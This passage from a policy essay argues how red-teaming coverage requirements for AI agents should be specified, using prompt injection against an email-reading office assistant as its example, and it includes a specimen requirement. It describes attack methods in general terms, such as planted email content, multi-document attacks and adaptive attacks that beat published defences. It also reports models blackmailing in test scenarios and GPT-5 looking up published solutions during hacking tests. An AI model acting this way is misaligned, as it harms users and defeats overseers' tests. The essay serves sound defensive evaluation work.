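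### Fixed lists or a risk assessment

The main argument for a fixed list is that an auditor can check compliance by counting the questions on each risk and seeing whether 90% of the answers were safe. To judge whether a developer's own risk assessment was sensible, the auditor would need to know the product almost as well as the developer does. A fixed list also removes the incentive to overlook risks, which developers have when they choose the tests themselves because each risk they identify creates more work.

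Practitioners Rathi and Nanaiah (2025) also argue, in *What is 'red teaming' and how can it lead to safer AI?*, that effective red teaming begins with policies that set out specific risks, categories of harmful behaviour and measurable thresholds. This supports having a list of categories, but a company could write its own, so it is weaker support for a list that a government imposes on everyone.

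The case for a risk assessment over a fixed list is that products and places differ. A list that suits a public chatbot in Beijing is a poor guide to testing a coding agent in Chicago. China's list of risks differs from AILuminate's list of hazards, which supports the World Digital Technology Academy's decision not to set a fixed list. A fixed list also makes some developers run pointless tests and misses the main danger of their product. For the office assistant, 50 malicious emails would reveal far more than 50 questions on regional discrimination.

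Lists of tests also become outdated. To limit this, China's standard requires the questions to be renewed every month, but its 31 categories stay the same until somebody revises the standard, and none of them is about an action. Developers can also fit a defence to the tests on a published list, as with the filter in Maiorano's study.

Fixing the categories determines less about testing than either side tends to assume. China's standard lists what an answer must not contain but lets the assessor choose the method of attack, so much of the question bank could be mild. The World Digital Technology Academy defines levels of attack but does not specify which risks to test. Combining China's 31 risks with the Academy's four attack levels would give a tester 124 cells, but none would specify a test involving an email, a web page or a payment.

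A fixed list of required tests is the better choice for known attacks that affect most products of a type. For example, any agent that reads outside text is exposed to indirect prompt injection, so a developer has no legitimate reason to skip testing for it. A risk assessment is better at finding risks specific to one product. It works best as an addition to the list, because developers allowed to replace the list with it could use it to avoid inconvenient tests.

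A minor rule in China's standard suggests how a list can allow exceptions without giving the developer a free choice. The developer of a specialised model may leave irrelevant subjects out of the bank of questions that the model should answer, but then has to move them to the bank of questions that it must refuse. A developer who says that her medical chatbot does not deal with geography, for example, has to show that it declines geography questions. By the same logic, a developer who says that her office assistant cannot make payments would have to ask it to make some and show that none goes through.

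## What a coverage requirement would need to specify

A developer can mark every category in a taxonomy as covered while testing almost nothing. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited 43 attacks on agents that read email and files. The testing program inserted an attack only if the description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it ran the scenario without the attack and gave no warning. 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, but the program still counted them as attempts.

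A coverage requirement therefore has to define a valid test as well as list the cells. Allahbakhsh and colleagues offer a starting point for individual tests. Their scenarios record what the adversary can do, the system's initial state, the input, the effect the tester expects, what the system did and which objective this violated. For the office assistant, one objective might be that files go only to addresses the user chose. A whole test programme needs more, because a developer can choose the wrong tests even if each one is well described.

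### The list, its exclusions and its combinations

A coverage requirement has to specify a taxonomy, its version, and its rules for borderline cases. Otherwise a developer can choose a version that predates the attacks she didn't test, and two honest developers can both report 90% coverage when they tested against different lists of failure modes.

The requirement should make developers demonstrate on the finished product that each cell they exclude does not apply, and publish the demonstration with the results. Otherwise, they could declare cells inapplicable because they are inconvenient.

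The requirement should also specify how to count runs in which the attack never reaches the agent. *MetaPI* (2026), a method for building prompt-injection benchmarks, records these runs separately and calculates two success rates, one over all attacks and one that excludes only the attacks confirmed not to have reached the agent. If 20 of 300 attacks succeed and 100 are confirmed not to have reached the agent, the rates are 6.7% and 10%. A developer who can choose between them after the test will probably publish the lower one, so the requirement should make developers report both.

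The requirement also has to specify which combinations to test, or a handful of tests could meet it. Testing every combination is reasonable for the few actions that do serious, irreversible damage, and pairs may be enough for the rest. Some attacks also need more than one document. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes the StepJack benchmark, in which an attack is spread over several pieces of content that work only when the agent processes them together. A tester who plants one item per run cannot find this weakness.

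### What the attacker knows and can spend

A coverage requirement would need to specify the attacker's access and knowledge. Otherwise, a developer could meet it by testing against an attacker who knows nothing about the product. Shaw's attacker can put text into emails, files and databases that the agent will read, but cannot see the user's request or change the agent's instructions. An attacker with static knowledge knows the agent's tools and general behaviour, while an adaptive attacker also knows its defences and designs attacks to get around them.

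The *budget* is the number of attempts, time and computing power available to the attacker. A February 2026 system card from Anthropic gives attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If the requirement did not fix the setting and the budget, a developer with similar results could truthfully report 0%, 17.8% or 78.6%.

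Researchers make this mistake too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 attempts at each harmful request, while the older one had one. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, to an old Llama 2 model set to give highly varied answers, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. A requirement should therefore say whether the rate is per attempt or per goal, and how many attempts each goal gets.

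### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Fixed attacks are a poor test of a defence built with those attacks in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Two defences that change the agent's prompt had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time.

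Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their attack success rates therefore apply to determined attackers and are weak evidence of how often ordinary ones succeed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found a gap between fixed and adapted attacks. Defences with low attack success rates under fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% under adapted ones.

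The results of adaptive testing depend on the attackers' skill, so two teams can get different rates for the same product. A requirement should include a fixed set of attacks for comparisons and an adaptive set for realism, and keep their results separate. Exceptions are tolerable if the developer declares them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) bases every figure on an attacker who knows the defence, except for one defence that the researchers lacked the resources to attack this way, and it states this exception.

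Testers also need to measure how useful the system remains, because an assistant that ignores all email will resist every attack sent by email. The test protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares how much work an agent completes with and without the defense. It also counts how often the agent asks its user for approval. This count is a useful addition because a developer could stop most attacks by having the agent ask about everything, which wears users down.

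### Trials, configuration and retests

If the requirement sets no number of trials, one failed attack is enough to fill a cell. The right number depends on the claim. Showing an attack success rate below 5% takes 59 varied attacks without a success, and showing a rate below 1% takes 299. Shaw calculates that a tester comparing two versions of an agent needs 62 attacks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 35%. By the same method, detecting a drop from 10% to 5% takes about 435 attacks on each version.

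Each attack should also have a control run without the planted content, as in *AgentSecBench* (2026), so that the tester does not blame the attack for the agent's ordinary mistakes.

The results apply only to the configuration tested, including the model, its standing instructions, tools, permissions and defences. If the developer does not have to record these, she can test the assistant with approval switched on and sell it with approval switched off. *MetaPI* stores each result under a code calculated from the attack, the models, the system prompt, the defence and the number of steps the agent may take. Changing any of them produces a new code, so nobody can attach an old result to a new configuration by accident.

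The requirement also has to list the events that make a test result expire. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured an attack success rate of 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for the later Fable 5, but 8.19% for the minor release that followed. Between those last two releases, the success rate of single persuasive messages, which took the least effort of any attack in the study, rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. A rule that required new tests only after major releases would have missed this. A tester would need about 270 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall rise, so a check with 20 attacks would be of little use.

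Badagi and colleagues warn that companies that host models can update them without telling the developers who build on them. They recommend running evaluations continuously and repeating them after every change to the model or the prompt. Repeating a full adaptive test after every small prompt edit would be excessive. A developer could rerun the fixed attacks after small changes and on a regular schedule, and repeat the adaptive tests when the product gets a new model, tool or type of input.

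### How the tester decides that an attack succeeded

A tester can usually check an agent's actions in a log, but knowing which tool the agent used may not show whether an attack succeeded. The program that Shaw audited counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. In many scenarios the user's own task needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and did its job still counted as compromised. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking what the agent had done with the tool, such as where it sent a file, and the measured attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

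In one case, correcting the test lowered the reported attack success rate against an open model from 62.8% to 0%. The model had reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks but never followed it.

Judging answers is harder. Testers usually leave it to an automated judge, which is either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with a set of instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the judge's errors affect the result:

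measured rate = (true rate × hit rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

The *hit rate* is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. In their example, attacks on two systems succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate 30% on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second, so it reports attack success rates of 60% and 46%. A buyer would think the second system is safer, although the two differ only in how the judge scores their answers.

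False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that the simple keyword-matching judges in most red-teaming tools flag about 90% of successful attacks and about 30% of failed ones. If 5% of attacks succeed, such a judge will report a success rate of about 33%, and only about one in seven of its reported successes will be real. The researchers noticed the problem when their own tool reported a large number of jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

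Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers.

| Judge | Share of reported successes that were real | Share of real successes it found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

The three general models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do better. Developers should still have to measure a judge's errors before choosing it, because the last one in the table would make almost any product look safe.

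Gao recommends checking a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand and multiplying the reported attack success rate by the share of reported successes that were real. That sample has to come from the same test as the reported rate. About 45% of the answers in Gao's set were harmful, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. In a test where only 5% of attacks succeeded, the same classifier would report about 20%. Multiplying by 83.5%, the share of reported successes that were real in Gao's set, would reduce this to 17%, still more than three times the true rate. Solving the formula above for the true rate gives the correct 5% if the false-alarm rate is 16%, but about 2.6% if it is 18%. For a product that resists most attacks, it is safer to have people check every reported success and a sample of the reported failures.

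*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers to attacks and found that four automated judges did little better than chance. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes almost all of them agreed on a wrong label. The judges would have been right more often on a full set of answers, however, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge can recognise. *RedDarwin* (2026) found that a newer judge agreed with one person on 95 of 100 sampled answers and with another on 96. The judge's labels gave an attack success rate of 47%, compared with 42% and 45% from the two people's labels.

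These results justify requiring developers to publish an automated judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate, but they don't justify banning automated judges. Developers should measure both rates separately for each product and type of attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

### Unlisted failures and the report

The requirement should reserve part of the testers' effort for open search, because if it covers only listed failures, they have no reason to look for others. There is some evidence that this is worthwhile. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes an automated search that found 47 vulnerabilities in one open model, and classes 12 of them as new attack patterns. No study establishes the right share of effort, so any figure in a standard would be a judgement. An auditor can check how many hours the testers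 spent and what they tried, but not whether they searched well.

The report should give results for each cell as well as any average. Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes: a confirmed failure, a failure only under certain conditions, a change in behaviour that breaks no objective, an ordinary error with no feasible attack behind it, and no observed failure. "No observed failure" applies only to the scenarios the tester tried, so the report should not replace it with "secure".

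### An illustration for the office assistant

The example below does not come from any standard. It applies to an assistant that reads email and can send files.

1. The developer shall run at least the number of attacks in each cell of the table. Only attacks that reach the assistant count, and no more than ten in a cell may come from one template.
2. At least a tenth of the attacks in each cell shall use each of the six classes in PIAtlas (October 2026). In the image and document cells, a further tenth shall be changes to images that contain no readable words.
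3. The attacker can send email to the company, knows the assistant's instructions and defences, and cannot see inside the model. The attackers shall have at least 80 working hours. They shall develop their attacks on one set of tasks and count only results from another.
4. Before each run, the tester shall list the files, messages and stored notes that the user's request calls for. The attack succeeds if the logs show any others. If an automated judge makes any of these decisions, two people shall check every success it reports and 200 of the failures.
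5. The testers shall spend a fifth of their hours on failures outside the table, including some runs in which several copies of the assistant share a folder.
6. The developer shall repeat all the tests after a change of model, tool or input type. She shall rerun a fixed set of at least 300 attacks after any other change, and every month.
7. The developer shall report every cell separately, together with the configuration and the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completes.

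| Input, arriving by email | Read | Send | Remember | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 59 | 299 | 299 | Excluded |
| Image | 59 | 299 | 299 | Excluded |
| Document | 59 | 299 | 299 | Excluded |
| Audio | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The developer excludes audio because the company's mail server removes sound files before the assistant receives a message. To justify this, she sends recordings in 30 formats and uses the logs to show that neither sound nor a transcript reached the model. She excludes payments because the assistant has no payment tool, and shows that 30 requests to pay an invoice moved no money. This second exclusion covers only payments made by the assistant itself. An attacker could still make the assistant write to the finance department and ask for a payment, so the testers have to include such attacks under "send".

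With these exclusions, nine of the 16 cells remain, and the minimum is 1,971 attacks. A line of the report might read as follows, with invented figures:

> In the "document, email, send" case, attackers who knew the defences sent 312 attacks against Assistant 4.2 (configuration 7F3A). Of the 299 that were delivered, 9 succeeded (3.0%; 95% interval 1.6% to 5.6%). The assistant told the user about 2 of those 9, and the result is recorded as a confirmed failure.

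The specimen has no pass mark, because coverage describes what a developer tested, and somebody else has to decide whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable. An auditor could check nearly all of the specimen from records, but not the attackers' skill, and 80 hours of work by a beginner would satisfy the third rule. A standard could reduce this problem by requiring the team to first break a reference assistant with known weaknesses.

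### Will developers train to the list?

Developers will probably train their models on scenarios like those in a required test, and the results can then be misleading. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's models could do something unethical, such as blackmail, to achieve a goal. When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios, the rate of bad behaviour fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training examples also explained the reasons for behaving well. But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it made the problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

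A developer who trains against a listed attack at least fixes the vulnerability to that attack. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak. A standard can also publish its categories while an outside tester keeps the individual attacks secret. Adaptive attackers will write new attacks anyway.

This reply fails when the weakness is general, such as obeying instructions in a stranger's email. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that models trained on attacks remain easy to break when the training examples include too few strategies. Secrecy also works only if someone other than the developer writes the tests and keeps them off the internet. In tests of hacking skills, CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved some tasks by looking up published solutions.

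### Do published categories help attackers?

Attackers can already read the catalogues from MITRE, OWASP and NIST, and turning a category such as "instructions in an image" into a working attack still takes a lot of work. Security engineers also traditionally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, so a defence that depends on keeping the list secret is weak.

This argument supports publishing the categories, but it does little to justify publishing the results or the attacks. A report that gives a 3% failure rate for documents and 0% for images shows an attacker where to start. Publishing working attacks is even more dangerous. In the competition that CAISI helped to analyse, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, so a company that published its test attacks could put its competitors' customers at risk. It would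 be safer to publish the categories and the method, and to give the results for each cell to auditors and buyers in confidence, at least until the developer has fixed the failures. However, the public would then be unable to compare products in detail.

### Can small firms pay?

If each of the 1,971 runs in the specimen cost ten cents, running the attacks would cost about $200, far less than the 80 hours of skilled work. But one of the studies above used only 40 cases per model because running every adaptive attack on every case was too expensive.

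Shared tools reduce the cost of testing. CAISI has published its improvements to AgentDojo, which took its staff several days, and Gao checked all four judges on a single free graphics processor. A small firm can also use its model supplier's test results, but those results cover only the model. The firm's own instructions, tools and permissions can create weaknesses that the supplier never tested, and nobody else will develop attacks against them.

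Exempting small firms would be a mistake, because a customer whose contract leaks loses just as much when the supplier is small. Tying the amount of testing to what the product can do makes more sense. A firm that cannot afford to test whether strangers can make its assistant send files could remove that ability, or it could restrict sending to addresses an employee has approved and test only the restriction, which is a much smaller job.

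### Will the list be out of date?

An old list is useful because old attacks, such as indirect prompt injection, still work. The release number, the retests and the hours of open search also give a developer several chances to catch newer attacks.

Standards committees work slowly, as the ISO/IEC project on red teaming shows, while catalogues such as ATLAS can change every month. If a standard referred to the latest release of an outside catalogue, the requirement would change without a vote, and the catalogue's editors would in effect be writing rules for companies that had no say in them. It would be better for the standard to fix the axes, the trials and the reporting, and for a named body to revise the list of attacks on a set date each year, with a few months' notice.

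Even a yearly revision would mostly add entries under existing headings, but the break-in at Hugging Face showed that the taxonomy was missing an axis. Adding an axis changes every cell in the table and makes old results hard to compare with new ones, so a committee will be reluctant to add one until an incident forces it to.
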